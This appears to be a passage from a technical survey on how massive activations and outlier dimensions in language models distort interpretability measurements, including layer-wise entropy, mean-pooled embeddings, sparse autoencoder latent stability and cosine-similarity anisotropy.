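The resulting maps are much easier to read. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 percent of the original model's behavior and only 9 for the sparse model's. But the training also reorganized the network. On two standard tasks, 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both models. Of the connections that remained active in a sparse head, only 5 to 10 percent were among the strongest in the original head, compared with 2 to 5 percent for heads paired at random. The sparse maps describe the retrained model well, but they are weak evidence of which tokens the original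 GPT-2 connected.

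## Middle-layer compression produced by a single token

The first token's extreme vector also distorts measurements computed over a whole text. One such measurement seems to show that language models squeeze a text's token vectors into very few directions in their middle layers and spread them out again near the end, a pattern researchers call a compression valley.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found a deep valley in Pythia 410M, little compression in BERT, which reads text in both directions, and a fairly flat curve in Mamba, which uses a running state instead of attention. The valley is deeper in larger Pythia models and deepens during training. They explained it as an information bottleneck, in which a model trained to predict the next token discards details it doesn't need in its middle layers. They also used each layer's vectors as embeddings, which represent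 whole texts in tasks such as search and classification. On 32 such tasks, intermediate layers beat the final layer by up to 16 percent.

### Entropy and the top singular value

Put the residual-stream vectors of a text into a matrix $X$ with one row per token. The squared top singular value, $\sigma_1^2$, is the largest sum of squared projections that the tokens can have on any single direction. The next one, $\sigma_2^2$, is the largest sum at right angles to the first direction, and so on. Matrix-based entropy turns these into shares of the total and measures how evenly they are spread:

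$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j.$$

If all the vectors lie along one line, the top share $p_1$ is 1 and the entropy is 0. If $T$ vectors have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, every share is $1/T$ and the entropy is $\ln T$, its maximum. The calculation resembles principal component analysis without subtracting the mean over tokens. It uses squared lengths, so a token with a vector a hundred times as long as another's counts ten thousand times as much.

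### One long vector is enough

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single long vector forces the entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_0$, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i.$$

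The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. The proof sums the squared projections of all tokens onto the direction of the first token. The first token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$. Since $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest such sum over all directions, it is at least $M + \alpha R$.

The total of all the squared singular values is $M + R$, so the top share is at least $p = (M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$. The entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other directions. With $r$ directions in all, this gives

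$$H \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1).$$

For example, if a text has 100 tokens, and the first vector has length 1,000 while the other 99 have length 10 and are at right angles to it, then $M$ is 1,000,000, $R$ is 9,900 and $\alpha$ is 0. The top direction accounts for at least 99.0 percent of the total, and the entropy is at most 0.10 nats (measured with natural logarithms), compared with a maximum of 4.61.

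In this example the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H = 0.055 + 0.0098\, H_{\text{rest}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other 99 tokens by themselves. If those 99 vectors all point the same way, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 0 and the total is 0.055. If they are at right angles to one another, $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 4.60 and the total is 0.10. The measure barely distinguishes these two extremes.

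Changes in vector length can also produce the apparent re-expansion in late layers. If the 99 ordinary vectors grow from length 10 to length 100 without changing direction, the maximum entropy rises from 0.10 to 2.98.

### Evidence from language models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models with between 410 million and 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 math word problems, and three models with 70 to 120 billion parameters on a single problem. The entropy falls in the layers where the first token's vector becomes extremely long. Within each model, they correlated the change in this vector's length from one layer to the next with the change in entropy. The correlation averaged −0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across models.

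This correlation mainly shows that the two quantities jump in the same layer. Neither changes much in most layers, so one or two large jumps can produce nearly all of the correlation, just as a single extreme token did for two independent coordinates. In Llama 3 8B the correlation is hardly defined, because the first token is already extreme in almost every layer, which leaves few changes to compare.

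In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the upper bound on the entropy almost coincides with the measured value, and it stays very close even without the alignment term. The lengths of the vectors are therefore enough to predict the entropy of these layers quite accurately. In late layers, the ordinary tokens' vectors grow, the gap in length between them and the first token's vector narrows, and the entropy recovers. Gemma 7B shows the same dip in entropy, but its first token's vector is long from the start, and the dip appears when the other vectors shrink.

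Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measured entropy in their Llama 3 8B ablation, which kept the first token's vector short and eliminated attention sinks. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. The plotted quantity is probably normalized entropy, as some of the paper's captions call it, which usually means entropy divided by its maximum. An entropy of 0.5 bits would correspond to only 1.4 equally strong directions, so the text would still be highly compressed. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, which build up their massive activations in several stages, removing one stage weakened the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

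The ablation shows that the first token causes the low entropy. It leaves open whether the other tokens were compressed in the first place.

### The other tokens by themselves

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to drop the first token and recompute the entropy. Delisle and Tan (2026) made a closely related measurement in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They pooled tokens from up to 128 Wikipedia texts, subtracted the mean, and computed the first principal component's share of the variance in a middle layer, with and without the first position of each text.

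| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no beginning-of-sequence marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual marker, the compression disappears. The variance shares also limit the entropy. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the entropy is at most 0.43 nats if the top direction holds 96.6 percent of the variance, and at least 3.5 nats if no direction holds more than 2.9 percent. Dropping about 1 percent of the tokens therefore raises the entropy at least eightfold.

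In Pythia and Qwen2.5, dropping the first position changes almost nothing, possibly because these models have other extreme tokens later in the text that point in the same direction as the first. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs (2025)* found such tokens in a speech recognition model based on Llama, where later sink tokens align closely with the first from layer 2 onward. One such token would be enough, because if the example had a second token of length 500 in the first token's direction, deleting the first would still leave 96 percent of the total in that direction.

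Results for a related model support this explanation. In layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, Delisle and Tan removed every token whose vector was more than five times the median length. This removed only 0.8 percent of the tokens but lowered the top share from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. Raising the cutoff to 20 times the median removed the same share of tokens and gave the same result, so there is a wide gap in length between extreme and ordinary tokens. They don't report this test for the Pythia models or Qwen2.5 in the table, so ordinary tokens in those models may still share a dominant direction.

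*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that just one or two components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had activations of around 8,000. Llama 3 8B required hundreds of components at every depth. However, its largest recorded activations were only 30 to 40, which suggests that the measurements did not include the first token.

### What the layers receive

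Normalization gives all these vectors about the same length before they enter an attention or feed-forward layer. In the 100-token example, this cuts the first token's share of the total from 99 percent to 1 percent, and the entropy can again be as high as 4.61.

Skean and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured entropy at several points within each layer. The vectors were only mildly compressed before attention and in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, but entropy dropped sharply after the model added those outputs to the residual stream. The very long vector sits in the residual stream, which would explain the drop more simply than their interpretation that residual connections filter out noise. Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia 160M also support this explanation, since the top share falls from 64 percent in the last layer to 6 percent after the final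 normalization.

### A stage of computation?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as the middle of three stages. They propose that a model mixes information between tokens in roughly the first 20 percent of its layers, compresses it until about 85 percent of the way through, and refines it for prediction in the rest. Part of their evidence comes from attention and doesn't depend on the entropy of the vectors. They measured how broadly each token spreads its attention and found a sharp drop once massive activations appear. Heads that attend mostly to a sink move less information between tokens, so a stage with little mixing is plausible.

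The claim that the middle layers compress the text's content is much weaker. Compression is supposed to explain why embeddings work best at intermediate depths, but Skean and colleagues' comparison counts against this. Intermediate layers also beat the final one in BERT and Mamba, neither of which has a deep entropy valley. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that embeddings get worse on classification, retrieval and similarity tasks at 40 to 60 percent of the depth, close to the entropy minimum. They saw a similar dip in a model with full attention, whose entropy hardly changes from layer to layer, so entropy is evidently a poor guide to how useful a layer's vectors are.

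*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) proposes that models first compress a multiple-choice prompt and then compare the candidate answers. The valley appeared in all 14 models tested, on 12 sets of questions. In the three models measured at every layer, its lowest point stayed in the same layer when Eliasof reworded the instructions, reordered the candidates or replaced the correct answer. Eliasof treats this stability as evidence of a general stage of processing. But we would also expect it if the measure mostly reflects a token whose vector hardly depends on the text, and none of the controls excludes that token.

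In one control, Eliasof gave every token's vector the same length, and the valley survived in 91 percent of cases, compared with almost 100 percent before. This control does not fully remove the influence of an extreme token, because Eliasof subtracted the mean over tokens before equalizing the lengths, and an extreme token has a large effect on the mean. In the 100-token example, the first token alone moves the mean by 10, which is the length of an ordinary vector. Subtracting the mean therefore gives all 99 ordinary tokens a shared component, which raises their cosine similarities from 0 to about 0.5. Equalizing the lengths before subtracting the mean would avoid most of this.

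Another of Eliasof's experiments shows that ordinary tokens keep their content at the bottom of the valley. Eliasof copied the vectors of one candidate answer from a second prompt into the original run at that depth. The model's top choice switched to the copied candidate in about 10 percent of cases, so the vectors must still have carried information that distinguished that candidate from the others.

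The question also matters for model design. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained models with narrower middle layers, which reached the same loss as standard models with an estimated 22 percent less computation. They report that the design reduces the collapse of representations in the middle layers. The saving doesn't depend on the explanation, but higher entropy alone could mean only that the longest vector now exceeds the others by less.

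### Random word pairs with a similarity of 1

Mean-pooling, a common way to get one vector for a text, averages the vectors of all its tokens. It has the same problem. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared how several models represent pairs of related words, and ran into this problem while debugging. In the models with causal attention, mean-pooling gave cosine similarities of about 1.000 for practically any pair, including random ones.

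Short inputs that share a very large first-token vector almost inevitably have similar average activations. Suppose two inputs have four tokens each, with the same first vector of length 1,000 and three unrelated vectors of length 10. The first token contributes a length of 250 to each average, and the other three together contribute about 4.3. The cosine similarity between the averages is 0.9997, but it would be 0 without the first token.

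When Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the first position from the averages, differences between word pairs became measurable. In Qwen2 0.5B and Mistral 7B, related words were then significantly more similar than chance at all five depths tested. Synonyms were a harder test, which only Mistral passed at every depth.

Mean-pooling may also explain part of the dip that Rizwan and colleagues found. Their averaged embeddings often got worse at middle depths, while their last-token embeddings mostly leveled off or improved slowly. Mean-pooling can't explain the whole dip, because they also found that individual tokens' vectors were least useful for identifying the tokens' words at about the same depths, and a single extreme token has little influence on that test.

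Skean and colleagues measure how distinctly a model represents different texts using dataset entropy, which is also computed from mean-pooled vectors. If those averages include the first token, the texts will look alike for the same reason as the random word pairs. Here, subtracting the average over texts would remove most of the problem, because the first token adds nearly the same vector to the mean of every text of a given length. Its contribution changes with text length, so when lengths vary it is safer to leave out the extreme tokens before averaging.

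## Sparse autoencoders trained on activations with outliers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability because people can describe many of these directions in words, such as "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency". An SAE is trained to reduce the squared error of its approximation, and tokens with extreme activations dominate this error just as they dominate averages.

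Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the usual formulas. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$ are the latents, which far outnumber the coordinates of $x$. Each latent has a decoder direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ with norm 1. The function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up only a few directions. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping few latents active. Older SAEs add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the latents' values. TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and penalize the number of active latents.

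Squared errors along perpendicular directions add up. If the first principal component holds a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, $U$, splits into

$$U = w\,U_{\text{top}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

With $w = 0.97$, a 1 percent error along the top component adds as much to the loss as a 32 percent error in all other directions together. Training therefore prioritizes the top component. Once the SAE fits that component almost perfectly, $U$ is about $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$, which is tiny even when the SAE reconstructs the other directions poorly. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the top component unexplained.

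### Comparing two training runs

The latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random initial weights, which researchers vary by changing a number called the seed. A latent that reflects something in the model should reappear when the seed changes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds. They then matched the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched encoder weights and decoder directions separately, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions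 typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a match at 0.7 is not due to chance. Only 42 percent of the latents were shared, and 30 percent in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty.

This would matter less if the latents that fail to reappear were unimportant. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that these latents were mostly unimportant. They silenced random sets of stable latents, which reappeared in nearly every run, and random sets of unstable latents, which reappeared in almost none. The unstable sets were four times as large, to compensate for those latents being active less often. Silencing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

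### The most important latents were the least shared

Delisle and Tan found the opposite at the very top of the ranking. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after the middle layer of ten models, usually with five seeds per model. The data consisted of five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. Each SAE had four latents per coordinate and kept up to 64 active at each token.

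They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction, feeding the result back into the model and recording how much the loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in the other SAE, a simpler test than Paulo and Belrose's. Requiring one-to-one matching instead made almost no difference.

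The table gives the percentage of latents shared between seeds for nine of the models. The last two columns show the results of two corrections, explained below.

| Model | Top component's share of variance | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, component removed | Top 50, aligned latents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 47.8 | 6.0 | 99.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6 | 5.5 | 73.0 | 77.5 |
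| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 66.2 | 39.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9 | 6.0 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 62.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 49.0 | 13.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 58.1 | 87.0 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 58.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |

In five of these models, only 2 to 7 of the 50 most important latents reappeared in another run, compared with an expected 23 to 31 for 50 latents picked at random. In the two Gemma models, where the top component is weakest, the most important latents reappeared more often than random ones, as one would hope. The result in the other five models matters in practice because researchers often study only the most important latents.

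### Many ways to build one direction

The top component is so large because of massive activations, which a few tokens carry in nearly the same direction. An SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose that a token's vector is 1,000 units long in direction $v$. One latent pointing along $v$ with a value of 1,000 reconstructs it exactly. So do two latents with the directions

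$$d_1 = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_2 = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u,$$

each with a value of 1,000, where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. Their sideways parts cancel. A second run may settle on a different sideways direction, at right angles to both $v$ and $u$. Its latents then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those of the first run, although both runs reconstruct the vector perfectly.

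Silencing $d_1$ leaves $500\,v - 870\,u$. Half of the original vector is missing, and the result has a large error along $u$, where the original had no component. The latent looks extremely important, but much of the damage occurs because the $u$ terms no longer cancel.

Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents tiles. Each model's SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1 percent of the latents in use, and at most 2.6 percent of them reappeared in another run. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5 7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active at an extreme token were at least partly aligned with the top component. To test the cancellation account, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the top component. This did 71 to 107 percent as much damage as removing the whole contribution, depending on the model.

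These results may be compatible with those from the 96 SAEs because tiles are rare, so a random sample of unstable latents would contain few of them. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents, taken together, span much the same subspace in every run. We would expect this if different runs divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

An L1 penalty should discourage tiles, because the two-latent solution needs values that sum to 2,000 instead of 1,000. When Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2, top-50 sharing rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. But the number of partly aligned latents also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run, so a single aligned latent had not replaced the tiles. The proportion of partly aligned latents that reappeared rose from 3 to 72 percent.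 The penalty apparently made the runs agree on how to divide the component, which the two-latent example doesn't explain.

The result also depends on setting latents to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's value, only where it was active, with positive values that it takes elsewhere, they avoided most of the problem in GPT-2. There, 83 percent of the top 50 were shared without any correction, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5 percent were. Replacement probably helps because massive activations hardly vary, so swapping one of a tile's values for another leaves the cancellation mostly intact.

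### Removing the top component

Delisle and Tan's main correction, which they call a bypass, has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation and estimate the top component $v$ from 50,000 tokens.
2. Remove each vector's projection onto $v$.
3. Train the SAE on what is left.
4. Add the projection and the mean back to the SAE's output before it returns to the model.

The last step is necessary because the model depends on the component. Replacing it with its overall average raised the loss of Llama 3.1 8B from 2.60 to 4.61. But the component carries little of the text's content. Classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion averaged 79 to 86 percent accuracy across models when given the full vector, but only 38 to 40 percent when given this component alone, which is not much better than guessing. Removing the component from the full vector changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

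A correction that takes less compute is to keep the existing SAE and drop from the ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with $v$ is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of latents and works about as well.

In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, with two seeds and one million training tokens, removing one component raised top-50 sharing from 4 to 86 percent (from 2 latents to 43). Removing up to 50 components gave sharing between 74 and 90 percent, so removing the first accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In the main experiment, which used more data and five seeds, sharing for this model rose somewhat less, from 13 to 83 percent.

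The corrected rankings are more useful for some purposes. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B with the original ranking, but with the aligned latents excluded it worked in 9 percent of cases in GPT-2 and 32 percent in Pythia-1.4B. It never worked in Pythia-160M with either ranking. After the bypass, the top latents were also easier for language models to describe in GPT-2, Qwen and the three Pythia models tested, but harder in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For classifiers using the 20 most informative latents for a task, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one point.

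Reconstruction outside the top component improved by 34 percent in Qwen2.5 7B but by only 1 to 5 percent in the other models. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 of the SAE's 64 active latents had directions partly aligned with that component in Qwen, compared with 3 in GPT-2. The cause is probably mean subtraction. Qwen's extreme tokens are so large that they pull the mean far from the ordinary tokens, so subtracting it gives every ordinary token the same large offset, which the SAE has to reconstruct each time.

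The bypass has little effect on the other latents. Sharing across the whole dictionary fell from 46.6 to 44.3 percent in GPT-2 and stayed between 44 and 68 percent in all models. Outliers therefore explain why the top of the ranking changes with the seed, but not why about half of all latents change with it. These SAEs were also small, and the passages were short, which makes extreme tokens unusually common. In a test of a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M, the top component accounted for 88 percent of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67 percent with 512 and 33 percent with 2,049.

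### When skipping the first token is enough

Many researchers deal with massive activations by skipping the first token. This reduces the dominant component's share of variance from 96.7 to 3.9 percent in GPT-2, but only from 92.4 to 88.2 percent in Pythia-160M. When Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of existing GPT-2 SAEs by their effect on later tokens only, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining.

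Counts for Pythia-1.4B support the explanation that Pythia models have other extreme tokens later in the text. About 2.9 percent of all tokens had extremely long vectors, but only about 1.3 percent of all tokens were first tokens. In GPT-2, the two figures were about 1.4 and 1.3 percent.

Delisle and Tan separated the two sources more directly by replacing the top component's value at each token with its average at that position in the text. This raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.929 to 3.933, while using a single average for all positions raised it to 4.728. Position is therefore almost the whole common cause in GPT-2. In Qwen2.5 7B, the position averages raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, because the model depends on large values at particular later tokens, whose positions differ from text to text.

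In Gemma 2 2B, dropping the first position left the top component with 66.7 percent of the variance, but dropping special tokens left it with 14.9 percent. Gemma's first token is a special token, so the two exclusions should give the same result. The software probably padded shorter texts on the left, so the first position usually held padding and the real first token came later. Code that drops the first position would then miss most of the extreme tokens without any warning.

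Excluding tokens from training by the length of their activation vectors avoids both problems, but the resulting SAE cannot reconstruct the extreme tokens that were excluded. This matters if the SAE's output later replaces the model's own activations. Inserting such an SAE into GPT-2 at every token raised the loss to 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Researchers who filter the training data should therefore leave the original activations in place at extreme tokens.

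### Exclusion and rescaling in released SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues trained Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, without activations from beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. For the chat-tuned version of Gemma, they also left out the tokens that introduce a user's message, which are the same in every document and have much longer activation vectors than other tokens.

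They also divided all activations at a given place in the model by one fixed number, so that their average squared length was 1. This let them use the same training settings across layers. It doesn't help with outliers, because a token vector that was a hundred times as long as its neighbors is still a hundred times as long after the division. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 instead normalize each token's vector separately, which does help. In one of these SAEs, the error outside the top component was 10.9 times the total error in the original units but only 1.03 times after normalization.

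By the same measure, excluding special tokens was enough at most of the Gemma Scope layers that Delisle and Tan tested. At those layers, the error outside the top component was 4 to 6 percent higher than the total error, but it was 25 percent higher at layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and 56 percent higher at layer 21 of the 9-billion-parameter model. In Gemma Scope 2, the successor, it was about twice the total error at the early and middle layers, even with special tokens excluded.

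Position also affects an SAE's error after these exclusions. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error is close to zero at the start of a text and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. The average error therefore depends partly on the length of the test passages.

### Archetypal SAEs and a shared starting point

Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal SAEs in 2025 to make latents more reproducible. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of fixed points in the data, usually the centers of clusters, with at most a small correction. Two runs of an archetypal SAE gave much more similar latents than two runs of an ordinary one.

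Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this mainly to initialization. All runs started from the same cluster centers and so had identical decoder directions before training, which makes the starting point a common cause of both sets of latents. To test this, they gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting point. On a scale where 0 means identical directions, two such SAEs for Pythia-160M differed by 0.112, compared with 0.170 for archetypal SAEs and 0.200 for ordinary ones with random starts. When both kinds had random starts, the archetypal SAEs converged more slowly.

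An offset in the data can make the latents look even more stable. The average activation in Pythia-160M is not zero, so all the cluster centers lie to one side of the origin. Their average cosine similarity with one another was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. A shared offset three quarters as long as the rest of each vector is enough to produce a similarity of about 0.36. Any method that keeps its directions close to the data will score as more stable than it is unless researchers subtract the mean first.

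Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardization step that would have removed the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. In their own comparison, Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean, so the shared starting point explains the apparent stability there without the offset. It is unclear how much the offset added to the original scores. They tested one layer of one language model and one class of images in a vision model, and did not vary the training settings.

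### Dense latents

Some SAE latents are active on a large share of tokens, even though the method looks for sparse features. Researchers have suspected that these dense latents are artifacts, and some have added penalties to get rid of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many of them reflect signals the model uses. The paper mostly studies Gemma Scope's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens.

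Researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore come from the activations, not from the training process. But this doesn't show that they are meaningful, because tiles also come from the activations and disappear when the direction behind them is removed.

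Better evidence comes from what the latents track and the effects of changing them. Some latents track position, with directions that correlate with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last period. Those that track position within sentences and paragraphs are most common before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. A model could use this information to predict when a sentence will end, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did not test that by changing these latents.

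They did test some other dense latents near the output, which lie along directions that barely affect which token the model prefers. Removing the information along one of these directions lowered the entropy of the predictions. This effect shrank considerably when they froze the normalization scale, so much of it works through that scale, as it does for confidence neurons.

In the middle layers, pairs of dense latents with opposite directions seem to follow the current topic. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering the model toward one latent in a pair often moved its continuation toward the topic that the latent had marked in that text. A language model judge then had to match each continuation to one of the two latents. It was unsure in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it was given examples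 from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. If these latents do mark the current topic, a single label such as "casino" would describe them badly.

These findings conflict little with Delisle and Tan's, because they mostly concern Gemma 2 2B, where the most important latents were similar across seeds, and Gemma Scope leaves out the special tokens where Gemma's largest values occur. In other models a latent can be both dense and a tile. Most tiles in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B are not dense, but in Qwen2.5 7B an ordinary token uses about a quarter of all the partly aligned latents, so some of those must be dense. The two studies overlap on one pair of dense latents that reconstructs most of the top component in Gemma 2 2B. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could not say what that pair represents, and they explain fewer than half of the dense latents overall. Deleting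 all dense latents as noise would remove signals that affect the model's predictions, but keeping them all means keeping some that nobody can yet interpret.

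## Outlier dimensions and cosine similarity between word vectors

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Some other coordinates are unusually large at most tokens, or vary unusually widely across them. These outlier dimensions distort cosine similarity, which researchers have long used to judge whether a model treats two words as related.

Older models such as Word2Vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector. A transformer computes a new vector for a word in every sentence. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared such contextual vectors in BERT, GPT-2 and the earlier model ELMo, and found that they tend to point the same way, which is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts, which is 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions. In GPT-2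 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors of all words occupy a narrow cone.

Ethayarajh also measured how similar a word's vectors are across contexts, and subtracted the average similarity between random words in the same layer to correct for the cone. Almost no similarity remained in GPT-2's last layer, so the model seemed to give a word like "dog" a nearly unrelated vector in every sentence.

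### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked whether the whole vector produces this similarity. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity splits exactly into one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Coordinate $i$'s contribution to the anisotropy is the average of term $i$ over random pairs of tokens. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for 0.13 percent of the anisotropy.

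Timkey and van Schijndel took 85,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, in sequences of 128, and sampled 500,000 pairs of them. They tested BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and XLNet (a transformer that learns to predict words in shuffled order). The table shows some of their most anisotropic layers. The last column gives the squared correlation between the original similarities and those recomputed without the top coordinate.

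| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variance in similarity explained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 4.6% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 96.7% |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 12.4% |
| XLNet, 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 2.8% |

One coordinate also accounted for 99.0 percent of the average similarity in XLNet's layer 10. In Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate accounted for much more than a tenth. Timkey and van Schijndel called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. After they removed the top five, the average cosine similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers. The vectors do form a cone, but it lies along a handful of axes, and the vectors are spread fairly evenly in the other coordinates.

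Removing five coordinates also changed the result for repeated words. In every layer, a word's vectors in different sentences were then clearly more similar to each other than the vectors of random words were.

### A large mean and a large variance

In XLNet's last layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the other 767 coordinates average about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The squared length of those 767 is about 767 × 0.77², or 455. If coordinate 667 were exactly 180 at every token, two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of

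$$\frac{180^2}{180^2 + 455} = \frac{32{,}400}{32{,}855} \approx 0.99.$$

More generally, let the constant coordinate be $c$, the length of the rest of each vector $n$, and the cosine similarity of the remaining parts $q$. The full similarity is then

$$\frac{c^2 + n^2 q}{c^2 + n^2},$$

or 0.986 + 0.014$q$ in the XLNet example. A constant coordinate lifts every similarity and squeezes the whole range from −1 to 1 into the range from 0.97 to 1, but it leaves the order of the pairs unchanged.

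This formula also shows why Ethayarajh's correction was insufficient. Subtracting the average similarity of random words removes the 0.986 but leaves the factor of 0.014. If a word's vectors in two sentences have a similarity of 0.6 in the other 767 coordinates, the corrected score is 0.008, which looks like no similarity. Dividing that score by 0.014 would have recovered the 0.6.

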